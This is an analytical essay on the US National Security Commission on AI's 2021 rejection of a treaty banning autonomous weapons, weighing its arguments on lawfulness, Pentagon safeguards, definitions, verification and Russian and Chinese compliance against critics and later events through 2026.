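# The US National Security Commission on AI and Its Rejection of a Ban on Autonomous Weapons, March 2021

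## What was the commission, and what did it recommend?

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was an independent advisory body that Congress created in 2018, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. On March 1, 2021, it advised the United States against a global treaty banning AI-enabled and autonomous weapons. The fourth chapter of its final report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, says such a treaty is "not currently in the interest of U.S. or international security" and backs the existing US policy of opposing one. The commission left room for narrower agreements and recommended five steps to reduce the dangers of these weapons.

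### Autonomous weapons and the talks about them

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. An AI-enabled weapon uses AI for some function, such as recognising targets, and may or may not be autonomous. For example, a drone that the start-up Neros entered in a 2026 Pentagon competition can fly itself to its target where communications fail, but an operator selects that target beforehand, according to the company's description in Terrill (2026), *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition*. The drone is therefore AI-enabled but not autonomous by these definitions.

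Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The Convention's members decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a result. They have been examining whether such weapons can comply with the laws of war, also called international humanitarian law (IHL), and whether new measures are needed to keep people in control of the use of force. The Convention's expert group agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019, but the members still had not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons by the time the commission reported.

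Most of the pressure for a ban came from outside the commission. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (now Stop Killer Robots, hereafter the Campaign), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, had been pushing for a treaty for about eight years when Reuters described its demand in a January 2021 story, which Arab News carried as *US commission cites 'moral imperative' to develop AI weapons* (2021). The Campaign wants the law to require meaningful human control over the use of force. In late 2019 it had 113 member organisations in 57 countries, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD Should Consider Truly Autonomous Weapons*. Breaking Defense counted 90 countries that wanted negotiations towards some kind of ban, while Reuters counted 30 that wanted a ban.

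The United States had a looser standard. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, did not prohibit autonomous weapons. According to NSCAI's summary of the version in force in 2021, designers had to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials had to approve any autonomous weapon with lethal capabilities when development began and again before the military fielded it. A change to the weapon's operating state required another round of testing. The appropriate level of human judgment varies with the weapon and the situation, and the commission considered that flexibility a strength.

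### The commission and its members

Congress created the commission through Section 1051 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. Its task, as quoted in NSCAI's *Preface* to the final report, was to recommend ways to "advance the development" of AI for US national security and defence. The same section also required the commissioners to consider the risks of military use and ethical concerns, but as part of a long list that included competitiveness, investment, the workforce and data standards. The commission's recommendations did not bind the president, Congress or the Pentagon.

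Congress appointed twelve of the fifteen commissioners, and President Trump's defence and commerce secretaries chose the other three, according to Fox Business' *Former Google CEO*. Schmidt had earlier led the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on new technology. He had openly disagreed with Google's 2018 withdrawal from Project Maven, a military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The vice chair, Robert Work, had been deputy secretary of defence under Presidents Obama and Trump. Four commissioners worked at large technology companies: Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle; Andy Jassy, about to become chief executive of Amazon; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; and Andrew Moore of Google. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* names the other nine as Steve Chien, Mignon Clyburn, Chris Darby, Kenneth Ford, José-Marie Griffiths, Gilman Louie, William Mark, Jason Matheny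 and Katharina McFarland.

The commission started work in the spring of 2019 and published an interim report that November. The report made no final recommendations, but the commission's direction was already fairly clear. The commissioners wanted the military to examine "concepts for AI-enabled autonomous operations" and worried that debate over ethics would "paralyze AI development". Breaking Defense noted that the 101-page report never used the phrase "human in the loop" and mentioned Directive 3000.09 only in a single footnote. Chapter 4 of the final report, by contrast, relies heavily on the directive.

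In January 2021 the commission released a draft of its final report and discussed it in public for two days. During that discussion, Work argued that autonomous weapons could be expected to make fewer mistakes in battle than people do, as Dastin and Dave (2021) reported in *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*. The commissioners approved the final text on March 1 and sent it to Congress and the president the same day. The vote was unanimous, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021), although the Microsoft and Google members abstained on a section about government partnerships with the private sector.

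The commission emphasized its openness, citing five public plenary sessions and more than 700 pages of draft material posted for comment. Some of this openness came only after a judge ordered it to make its meetings and records more accessible, following a challenge to its secrecy by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group.

### Four judgments and five recommendations

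The commissioners made four judgments in Chapter 4. They held that properly designed and tested AI-enabled and autonomous weapons can be used consistently with the laws of war, provided a human commander or operator authorises their use. They judged that existing Pentagon procedures could ensure that US weapons of this kind would be safe, reliable and lawfully used. They saw little evidence that US competitors, chiefly Russia and China, had equally rigorous procedures. They did not support a global ban because they believed that nobody could define the banned weapons or verify compliance, and that rivals would probably not keep their commitments.

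In its fourth judgment, the commission rejected a ban on "AI-enabled and autonomous weapon systems", a broader ban than the Campaign's proposed ban on weapons that operate without human control. A treaty against every AI-enabled weapon would also cover target-recognition aids that leave the decision to fire with a person, and it is much easier to argue against. But the commission's specific objections mostly concern autonomous weapons, so its case has substance despite the broad wording.

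The recommendations accept that these weapons are dangerous even if a ban is the wrong answer. Unchecked global use, the commissioners wrote, could lead to unintended escalation and unstable crises. They asked the US government to:

1. affirm publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek similar commitments from Russia and China;
2. discuss AI's effect on crisis stability in the existing security dialogue with Russia, and create an equivalent dialogue with China;
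3. work with allies on international standards for developing, testing and using AI-enabled and autonomous weapons;
4. pursue technical means of verifying future arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons;
5. fund research on technical means of preventing the weapons' proliferation.

Some of these recommendations came from outside the commission. In November 2020 the Arms Control Association organised a meeting where a group of arms control experts urged the commission's representatives to support human control over all nuclear decisions, talks with Russia and China about escalation, and automated "tripwires" that would stop a system from escalating without human approval. All of these ideas entered the report in some form, according to Klare (2021) in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, an article for the association.

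The commission was open to some limits. It wrote that its rejection of a ban "does not preclude other agreements or policies" on the strategic risks of these weapons, and it left open the possibility of regulating specific types of technology in future, once such an agreement could be verified. It required verification only for binding limits on the weapons themselves. The commissioners conceded that the nuclear pledge in their first recommendation could not be verified, but they wanted it because they thought it could still be stabilising. In their fourth recommendation, they asked the government to start work on the tools needed to verify limits on the weapons.

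### From the draft to the final text

Between January and March, the commissioners changed several sentences that directly concern the ban. The table compares the wording of NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) with the version they approved.

| Subject | January 2021 draft | March 2021 final text |
|---|---|---|
| A prohibition treaty | "not in the interest of U.S. or international security" | "not currently in the interest of U.S. or international security" |
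| AI that recognises targets | "can reduce cases of target misidentification" | has "the potential to reduce cases of target misidentification" |
| China | has "developed autonomous weapon systems" and is "actively proliferating them" | is "actively pursuing increased autonomous functionality" and exporting "armed drones with autonomous functionalities" |
| Russian ground vehicles in Syria | Russia "has reportedly deployed" them | Russia "has deployed" them |
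| Proportionality | the weapons may act against the laws of war, for example by "bypassing considerations of proportionality" | no such sentence |

Adding the word "currently" brought the headline sentence into line with reservations already in the draft. The draft contained the passage about other agreements and future regulation, in almost identical words, and said that a ban was impractical "at present" because nobody could verify it. Of all the changes, this one is the most likely to be over-read, because making the objection depend on present conditions sounds like a step towards the Campaign. The addition seems to have been deliberate, since Schmidt, Work and two other commissioners also used the word when they testified to the House of Representatives on March 12, calling a global prohibition "neither feasible nor currently in the interests of the United States" (Schmidt, Work and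 colleagues, 2021, *Joint Written Testimony*).

I think the edit on misidentification matters more to any reader weighing the humanitarian case, because that case depends on it.

In January the commissioners said the technology can reduce the number of mistaken attacks, but by March they said only that it might. They also added testing to several passages where they had mentioned only good design. Their first judgment, that such weapons can be used lawfully, did not change.

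The final wording on China is easier to defend. In both versions, the evidence for lethal autonomy was the manufacturer Ziyan's marketing of a drone as able to carry out autonomous, lethal strikes. That supports a claim about what China exports and how its companies describe it, but does not show that China had fielded autonomous weapons. The revision did not soften every claim, however. The commissioners dropped "reportedly" from the Russian example while citing the same *Forbes* article.

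The deleted sentence on proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, was probably about other countries' weapons rather than an admission about American ones. It came directly after a warning that weapons "developed by other nations" might not be designed to obey the laws of war. The final report kept that warning but lost the most concrete description of how such a weapon might go wrong.

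The comparison with the draft shows that the commissioners became somewhat more careful about their evidence but kept the same four judgments. It doesn't show who asked for the changes. The commission had invited public comment on the draft, so outside criticism may have played a part, and so may ordinary editing.

### The conflict-of-interest criticism

Critics also objected to the commission's membership. The BBC reported in *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats* that many of the companies that employed commissioners had bid for Pentagon and other government AI contracts. One was a $10 billion deal that Microsoft had won and Amazon was challenging in court. Jack Poulson, a former Google researcher who directs the watchdog Tech Inquiry, told Fox Business that technology executives sit on such bodies as experts but also act in their companies' interests, and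 that they "don't want significant regulation". He also complained that the commission had no members from human rights groups.

The reply was that commissioners served in a personal capacity, but this formal role did not remove their employers' interests. The Microsoft and Google members abstained on partnerships with industry, though not on autonomous weapons, which suggests that at least some commissioners saw the problem. According to EPIC, Schmidt's financial conflict-of-interest disclosure ran to 38 pages, far longer than his colleagues', and the government withheld all of it. CNBC later found, in reporting relayed by Slashdot, that he had also invested in AI start-ups while he was chair, but it found no indication that he had broken any ethics rules.

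The criticism only partly explains Chapter 4. The contracts in dispute were largely for cloud computing, and the US government already opposed a ban before the commission did. The criticism applies more strongly to the parts of the report that called for large increases in federal spending on AI.

Schmidt gained a direct stake in military drones in 2023, when he founded Perennial Autonomy. In 2026 the company won a Pentagon counter-drone contract worth up to $500 million and an order for 8,000 drones, as Terrill reported. The company did not exist when he signed the report, so it is not evidence of a conflict of interest in 2021, but he now has a commercial interest in the kind of technology that a prohibition treaty might restrict.

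## Can autonomous weapons obey the laws of war?

The commission starts its case against a ban by claiming that people can use autonomous weapons lawfully (Judgment 1) and that the Pentagon's procedures can ensure that American forces do so (Judgment 2). If no autonomous weapon could comply with the laws of war, using one would already be illegal, and the difficulty of policing a treaty would be a poor reason to keep building them.

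Judgment 1 is fairly modest. The commissioners wrote that well-designed and well-tested autonomous weapons "have been and can continue to be used" lawfully when a human authorises their use, not that such weapons are lawful in general. One type of weapon in one setting is enough to make the claim true. Human Rights Watch (2021), a co-founder of the Campaign, doesn't quite deny it. Its proposed treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people or lack meaningful human control, but would only regulate the rest. The dispute is mostly about which weapons can be used lawfully and in which settings.

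The words "have been" refer to weapons that have existed for decades, such as the US Navy's Phalanx gun and the Army's Patriot missile batteries, which can engage targets without a person firing each shot. These systems follow fixed rules, so engineers can work out afterwards why one fired, according to ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper addressed to Congress. Machine-learning systems learn their rules from training data, and their behaviour in unfamiliar conditions is hard to predict. The old record is therefore decent evidence about defensive weapons that shoot at missiles and aircraft, but much weaker evidence about a trained system that targets vehicles or people on the ground.

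### Distinction, proportionality and accountability

Distinction is the duty to tell civilians from combatants. The commission argued that increasingly accurate target recognition could reduce misidentification and so save civilians. This argument supports AI-enabled weapons more than autonomous ones, because software that recognises a civilian is as useful to a pilot as to a weapon that fires itself. Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine could recognise a fighter who is surrendering or an insurgent out of uniform, because recognising either depends on reading behaviour. The commission's text does not discuss either case.

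The commissioners wrote that designers "can and should" make weapons follow human judgments about proportionality, and that the moral reasoning remains the commander's job. They did not claim that a machine could weigh civilian lives against military advantage. Their position avoids the objection that machines cannot make this judgment, but a commander who makes it before launch has to rely on information about the area that may be out of date when the weapon strikes. Human Rights Watch argues that proportionality requires a decision at the moment of attack, because a small change in the facts can change whether the attack is lawful.

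The commission's treatment of accountability is the thinnest of the three. It says a human "can and should" answer for an autonomous weapon's development, testing, use and behaviour, as for any other weapon. It adds in an endnote that the commander is "clearly accountable" when a properly tested system correctly carries out the commander's intent, which nobody disputes. For a weapon that does something its commander did not intend, the endnote includes only a general duty on states to test carefully and ensure individual accountability.

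Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would create an accountability gap, because a court would struggle to convict a commander for an attack the commander could neither predict nor control, and victims would face legal obstacles in suing the programmer or manufacturer. The organisation repeated the argument in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) and added that opaque AI can prevent operators from understanding why a weapon selected its target.

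Autonomous weapons do leave a gap in accountability, but so do human soldiers. The laws of war treat intentional acts and serious negligence as war crimes, but generally not honest mistakes, so a soldier who shoots a farmer after reasonably mistaking him for a fighter may face no punishment. Autonomous weapons would add a class of errors for which there may be no individual decision to investigate.

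### One authorisation for a whole attack

The commission rejected the idea that a person must approve every step of an attack. It reasoned that once a human authorises an engagement "against a target or group of targets", the weapon can complete the later steps by itself and the human remains accountable. How many steps the weapon can complete alone depends on the uncertainty of its behaviour, the size of the threat and the time available to act.

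The commissioners said that a weapon operating for an extended period in a city, where conditions change quickly, may need human authorisation more often than one operating for a similar time under water or in space, where there are few civilians and conditions are predictable. Where "feasible and deemed necessary", they said, designers should build in points at which the weapon stops until a person has reviewed its status and approved its next actions. They warned that requiring approval of every step might push commanders towards unguided weapons that cause more collateral damage.

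This is sensible, but it sets no limit on how long or how widely a weapon may search, even in a city. Someone in the Pentagon would have to decide those limits. The warning about unguided weapons also addresses a stricter demand than campaigners make. They want meaningful human control over choosing and attacking targets, which does not require a person to approve every step.

The harder problem is establishing what the human has authorised. If a commander picks out a particular tank, letting a missile finish the attack is uncontroversial. But an autonomous weapon selects its own targets, so the commander approves only a type of target within some area and period. A March 2021 article in Just Security by writers from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, said that the user of such a weapon does not know exactly where or when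 it will strike, or who or what it will hit. Machine learning makes this worse, because even the developers may be unable to explain or predict what the software does.

Noel Sharkey, a spokesman for the Campaign, told the BBC more bluntly that the commission's approach "will lead to grave violations of international law". The Red Cross paper gives a better argument for this prediction. It also notes that the commission accepted the need for more human control in cities. The paper calls for strict limits on the types of autonomous weapon and the situations in which they are used, with a human able to supervise, intervene and switch the weapon off. The commission supports much of this as good practice but leaves the details to each state.

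Human checks also need enough time to work. According to ARI, the operator of a Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003 had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. People under such time pressure tend to accept what the machine recommends. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defence. It describes this as a bare minimum, though nearly ten seconds was too short in its own Patriot example.

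### Would autonomy save civilians?

Robert Work argued in January 2021 that autonomous weapons should make fewer mistakes than people. "It is a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis," he said, as Dastin and Dave reported.

Work had been less careful in 2019, when he accused campaigners of being willing to "take more civilian casualties" to stop a weapon that might exist one day, according to Breaking Defense (2019). The accusation holds only if autonomous weapons would reduce civilian casualties.

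The commission's main evidence was one 2018 study, *Redefining Human Control*, which Larry Lewis wrote for CNA, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US military. According to his biography at Just Security, Lewis had been lead analyst of a major military study of civilian casualties and had served on the US delegation to the Convention's talks on autonomous weapons.

Lewis's study drew on earlier analyses of US operations and did not test any autonomous weapons. It described six cases in detail: three mistaken attacks on civilians in Afghanistan and three friendly-fire incidents in Iraq. Lewis reported that misidentification accounted for about half of all civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan, but he did not give the underlying counts. The commission reported this as half of all civilian casualty *incidents*, a different measure because one incident can have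 many victims. It also called misidentification "the leading cause" of inadvertent engagements, while Lewis described it as about as common as collateral damage from attacks on valid targets.

The cases give mixed support to the commission's argument:

- **Kunar, 2011.** Soldiers who had come under attack every day for a week mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. They killed one girl and wounded four. Better image recognition might have helped here.
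- **Uruzgan, 2010.** Helicopters fired on a convoy, causing 23 civilian casualties. Imagery analysts had already reported that children were present, but the drone crew never passed this on to the troops on the ground. The identification was right and the communication failed.
- **Karbala, 2003.** A Patriot system classified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile. The operator put the system into its operating mode without checking the available information, and it fired automatically a few seconds later, killing the pilot. The machine made the first mistake and the human failed to catch it.

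Lewis concluded that having a human pull the trigger does not guarantee a good decision, and his cases support this. But the improvements he credited with saving lives in Afghanistan after 2009 were mostly changes in planning. Commanders studied the normal pattern of civilian life before an operation and placed snipers in advance to reduce the need for bombs and artillery. These changes left soldiers with fewer decisions to make in the heat of the moment, but people still decided whether to fire.

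Lewis also found reason not to trust better hardware to protect civilians. Drones in Afghanistan had high-resolution cameras and precise weapons, yet their rate of civilian casualty incidents was ten times that of manned aircraft. He blamed a complicated command structure, poor information sharing and misplaced confidence in the drones, but cautioned that the result was specific to that time and place.

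So the study is good evidence that better identification would save civilians, but only weak evidence for autonomy. Soldiers often fire because they believe they are in danger, as they did in all three Afghan cases. An autonomous weapon can take the risk of waiting, but so can a remotely controlled one, with a person still deciding whether to fire.

Lewis proposed a fair test, comparing the rates of mistaken attacks by autonomous and other weapons in actual use. He suggested that if autonomous weapons had the lower rate, the laws of war might even require states to use them as a feasible precaution. In 2021 nobody had made that comparison, and the commission did not ask for it.

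His later work points towards AI that assists people. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), which drew on analysis of several thousand incidents, mostly suggested starting with alerts for human operators. Software could warn that someone had walked into the target area, or that the vehicle on screen was no longer the one the crew had been following. Lewis and Ilachinski also observed that militaries were not choosing equipment for its value in protecting civilians. This matters for Work's hypothesis because a military can use faster target recognition to make fewer mistakes or to strike more targets. In the 2026 war with Iran, ARI writes, AI reportedly helped US forces strike at a pace that human teams could not have sustained, and the same operations produced targeting errors. Speed was clearly part of the appeal, though this doesn't show that AI caused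 the errors.

### Objections that accuracy would not answer

The Red Cross paper turned Work's phrase around and suggested there may be a moral imperative to exclude autonomous weapons that target people directly, even very accurate ones. It argued that software has no moral or legal agency, and that surveys suggest most people do not want an algorithm to decide who lives or dies. Comparing error rates cannot settle this objection, because it is about who makes the decision to kill, whereas Work was concerned with how many people die by mistake. The commission agreed that human judgment "must be involved in decisions to take human life", but it did not consider separate rules for weapons that target people.

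In Justice Everywhere's *What's the problem with killer robots?*, Sara Van Goozen, a political philosopher at the University of York, raised the separate danger that governments would go to war more readily if they could send machines instead of soldiers. She credited the commission with insisting on human judgment, which she thought made the accountability problem less serious, but she found little in its report about this danger. Judgment 1 does not resolve it, because a weapon could obey every rule of combat in a war that should never have started. But it also arises with remotely piloted drones, and Van Goozen herself doubted that a ban would solve it.

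### What happened to the Pentagon's safeguards?

The commission based Judgment 2 on the Pentagon's legal review of every new weapon, the approvals and testing that Directive 3000.09 required, and the lawyers who advise commanders in the field. It also credited the Pentagon with a record of "minimizing civilian casualties, and learning from its mistakes".

The commission's account was generous in places, even in 2021. It wrote that the ICRC had "lauded" the strength and transparency of US legal reviews, but the passage it quoted, from a 2006 guide, only lists the United States among eight countries that had shared their review rules with the ICRC. Lewis had warned in a CNA publication that traditional testing would not suit weapons that adapt over time, and the commission did recommend changes to testing elsewhere in its report. Lewis was also more critical of the Pentagon's record. In an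 interview for PBS's *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes*, he said that the military had processes for protecting civilians but that systemic flaws weakened them, so the same patterns kept recurring.

Work himself seemed to think that commanders would need more help. In April 2021 he proposed giving them an adviser on AI, modelled on the military lawyers who serve at every level of command, according to USNI News' *Artificial Intelligence Advocate Could Help Commanders in Battle* (2021). The adviser would explain the technology and raise concerns about collateral damage.

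In 2022 the Pentagon launched the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, which called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and closer study of the risks before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, as Allam (2026) reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. Current and former national security staff told her that the administration had also lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of target.

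Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the civilian-protection programme against the advice of senior officers, according to *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026). The Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work, according to *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). In September 2026 the United States sent no delegation to a NATO-hosted meeting of a civilian-protection group it had co-founded (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

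In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, and that May he ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to cut its staff by about half. Both steps weakened offices that could raise objections, though neither abolished legal advice or weapons testing.

CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports the Pentagon's acknowledged death toll for 2025, not counting its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. These deaths are not evidence that American autonomous weapons broke the law, and the civilian-harm programme did not exist when the commission wrote. In Judgment 2, the commissioners found existing procedures "capable of ensuring" lawful use. But procedures can do that only while officials keep and staff them, and a defence secretary was able to cut several of the safeguards within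 months, which indirectly weakens the judgment. Rose and Allam report that the Pentagon may partly restore the civilian-harm programme after the backlash.

The commission had foreseen a version of this danger, though mainly in other countries. It warned that competition could push states to field untested systems quickly and leave less time for human oversight, and it thought Russia and China were the most likely to give in to this pressure. By January 2026, Hegseth was calling for the US military to adopt AI at "wartime speed".

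## Why did the commission think a treaty would fail, and what did its critics answer?

In Judgment 4, the commissioners opposed a prohibition treaty because they thought autonomous weapons were hard to define, thought compliance was hard to verify, and doubted that Russia and China would act in good faith. The definition argument has weakened most since then, because countries agreed on a working definition in September 2026. The verification argument is the hardest to answer.

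### Defining the weapons

When the commission reported, countries had not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, and the commissioners doubted that one could be clear enough without "overly constraining existing U.S. military capabilities". A broad definition covers older defensive weapons such as the Phalanx and the Patriot, while a narrow one can exclude almost everything. In 2018 China proposed a definition limited to weapons that, among other things, nobody could switch off once they had started and that could teach themselves new abilities. Few militaries would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would restrict them very little.

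Human Rights Watch and the Campaign answered by proposing a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. It would ban weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, and weapons that recognise people from data such as weight, heat or sound. Countries would have to keep meaningful human control over the use of other weapons that choose targets by processing sensor data. The treaty's definition can therefore be broad, because much of what it covers would stay legal.

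The International Committee of the Red Cross made a similar proposal in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and allow others to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. A civilian bus that has carried soldiers would not qualify, because it may be carrying civilians again when the weapon strikes. A navy could keep a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, which would address much of the commission's concern about existing American weapons.

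Under these plans, countries would still have to agree on what makes human control meaningful. But the commissioners argued only against a ban on the whole category of autonomous weapons and did not discuss the two-part approach, although many governments had backed some version of it at the Convention's talks in September 2020.

The definition of a lethal autonomous weapon was still a major disagreement in October 2025, according to Liu's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). That December, the GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (2025) described such a weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The Convention's 128 members agreed on a final version in early September 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

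According to the United Nations transcript, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained the definition hours before the group adopted it. It depends on what a weapon can do, not on what its makers designed it to do. A weapon falls inside the definition if its operators give it a class of targets and let it choose which ones to attack, but seems to fall outside if it attacks only a particular enemy formation that they have picked out.

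This is clearer than anything in Chapter 4. The commissioners wrote about a human authorising an attack on "a target or group of targets", which could describe either case.

A week later, the US delegation welcomed the definition, saying that agreement had "long eluded us", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But the text is not binding, and Türkiye put on record that the definition leaves room for different understandings in future. Stop Killer Robots had argued in 2025 that the draft wording was good enough to start with, and that countries should save further debate for the treaty negotiations. That seems reasonable, since negotiators usually settle a treaty's definitions while they write it.

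The new definition supports the commission on one point. A Patriot battery that can fire automatically would probably count as autonomous even if its crew never used that setting. A ban on everything in the definition would therefore prohibit weapons the United States already has. This is a good argument against a total ban, but not against the two-part approach.

### One drone, two settings

The commissioners' second objection was that countries have no feasible way to show each other whether a weapon is autonomous. Suppose a drone carries a camera, a radio link, a warhead and software that recognises tanks. In one setting, the software marks a tank on the operator's screen and waits for approval. In the other, the drone attacks whatever the software marks. Switching between the two might only require changing one line in a settings file.

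An inspector could take the drone apart and find no physical difference between the settings. A test flight would show only how the drone behaved that day. Reading the software would reveal the autonomous setting, but the owner could delete it before the visit and reinstall it afterwards. NSCAI therefore thought inspectors would need access to the code at short notice. Even then, they would have to confirm that the rest of the fleet ran the same code.

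Countries have good reason to refuse inspections of this software, because an enemy who knew how it recognised a tank could work out how to disguise one. The commissioners expected governments to refuse, and Türkiye gave an early sign of this in September 2026, when it said it would join the consensus on the expert group's text but that nobody should read the text as requiring countries to share source code or training data.

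Under the 2026 definition, the drone counts as autonomous in both settings because it can attack without approval, so inspectors don't need to know which setting its operator used. They still need to know what the software can do, and an update could add the autonomous setting to a drone that lacked it. A rule requiring human approval for each attack would be harder to check, because inspectors would need evidence of what the operator did.

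To help verify compliance, the commissioners suggested that weapons could keep records of their operation that other countries could authenticate. Inspectors could spot-check these records if they suspected a violation. A record might show that an operator had approved a drone's attack without revealing how the drone's software recognises tanks. The records would have gaps, because a drone that explodes on its target destroys its own record unless it has already transmitted it, and a government could fly some drones with the recorder off. But the proposal shows that the commissioners considered verification a technical problem that might eventually be solved.

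### Can a treaty work without inspections?

Some weapons treaties have no routine inspections. The Convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no provision for inspections at all, and the United States, Russia and China have all joined it. China suggested the protocol as a model for autonomous weapons in 2020, according to Human Rights Watch. Members of the 1997 landmine ban report on their stockpiles every year and can vote to send a fact-finding mission, but they face no routine inspections.

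The United States doesn't always insist on verification in arms treaties, but the treaties on blinding lasers, landmines and biological weapons are weaker evidence that a ban on autonomous weapons would hold. Blinding lasers were of limited military use, and victims' injuries would help to reveal a violation. Landmines stay in the ground, where people can find them. Violations of a ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to detect, because a crater looks much the same whether a person or a computer chose the target. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors either, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it.

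The commission's own proposed pledge on nuclear launch is a more awkward precedent for its argument. The commissioners wanted the pledge even though nobody could verify it, and thought it "could still be stabilizing". If an unverifiable promise about nuclear launch is worth having, lack of verification alone can't rule out a promise about autonomous weapons.

The best defence of the commission is that countries have much less reason to cheat on a promise not to automate nuclear launch than on a ban on autonomous weapons. The commissioners called the nuclear situation "a classic prisoner's dilemma", but in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so a promise that nobody can check achieves little. The commissioners argued that a country would have less incentive to automate its nuclear launch if it felt confident that its rivals had not done so. This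 describes what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. A public promise can help to create that expectation.

An automated launch system could start a nuclear war by mistake and destroy the country that built it. A country that can retaliate after a first strike has little need for such a system. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who had advised the commission, made this point about the United States in March 2021, in CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021). Washington would give up almost nothing by making the pledge, because it restated existing policy.

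Autonomous weapons are closer to a real prisoner's dilemma. A drone that can attack without a radio link keeps working when the enemy jams its communications. If one side gave up such drones and the other secretly kept them, the first could lose battles before it discovered the violation.

I find this defence convincing against a total ban, but it changes the commission's argument. The argument now depends on countries gaining from cheating, as well as on nobody being able to verify the agreement. Countries might be able to accept an unverified ban on particular autonomous weapons that offered little military advantage. The commissioners did not look for such weapons. They insisted on verification even for limits on specific technologies, though they had waived it for nuclear launch.

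The nuclear case was also less simple than it would have to be for the defence to hold. The commissioners cited reports that Russia had once installed a "dead hand" system to automate launch, and they acknowledged in an endnote that leaders might delegate the launch decision to machines if they trusted them more than people. They still wanted the pledge, and the United States and China agreed on a version of it in 2024.

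### Would Russia and China keep their promises?

The commissioners expected commitments from Russia and China to be "empty ones". A treaty would then put pressure mainly on countries that obey international law, including the United States and its allies, and would do little to restrain the governments most likely to use autonomous weapons dangerously.

This argument built on Judgment 3, in which the commissioners doubted that rival countries' procedures were as rigorous as the Pentagon's. Neither Russia nor China had published anything like Directive 3000.09, and any procedures they did have were secret. The commissioners also cited the poor performance of Russian ground robots in Syria and China's export of armed drones such as the Blowfish A3, which Ziyan advertised for autonomous strikes.

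This is decent evidence that the two governments were less open than the United States and that Russia was willing to use unreliable equipment in combat, but it doesn't show whether they keep treaties. The robots Russia used in Syria had only "limited autonomous functionalities", and there was no agreement on autonomous weapons for the Blowfish sales to break. The commission could have made a stronger case against Russia from its record on arms control. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after finding that Russia had deployed a missile the treaty banned.

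Dastin and Dave reported that Mary Wareham, the Campaign's coordinator, objected to the commission's focus on competing with Chinese and Russian investments, which she said "only serves to encourage arms races". The commissioners partly agreed, since they had themselves warned about rushed and untested weapons. Helen Toner, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the same pressure at the CNAS discussion, saying that a military will try to keep up if an enemy might have weapons that react faster than humans.

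Wareham's objection is strongest where the commission's evidence is weak. If American planners treat a manufacturer's advertisement as a sign of what China will do, and Chinese planners read American reports the same way, the two countries can end up racing against weapons that neither has fielded. But she doesn't show that American restraint would have slowed Russia or China. She and the commission disagree mainly about whether countries can escape the race through a treaty or can only make it safer through better testing and talks between rivals.

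Russia's position has hardly changed. It stayed away from the September 2020 talks, objecting to their partly online format, and later said they had "no official status". According to the United Nations transcript, it told the other members in September 2026 that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each country should decide how to exercise human control. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that in November Russia rejected even the word "negotiate" in the conference's final report.

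This differs somewhat from what the commission predicted. A government planning to break its promise could have signed a treaty and enjoyed the good publicity. Russia has instead tried to prevent one, which suggests that it expects even an unverified treaty to put it at some disadvantage. The practical result is similar, though, because a treaty is unlikely to restrain Russia if Russia won't join.

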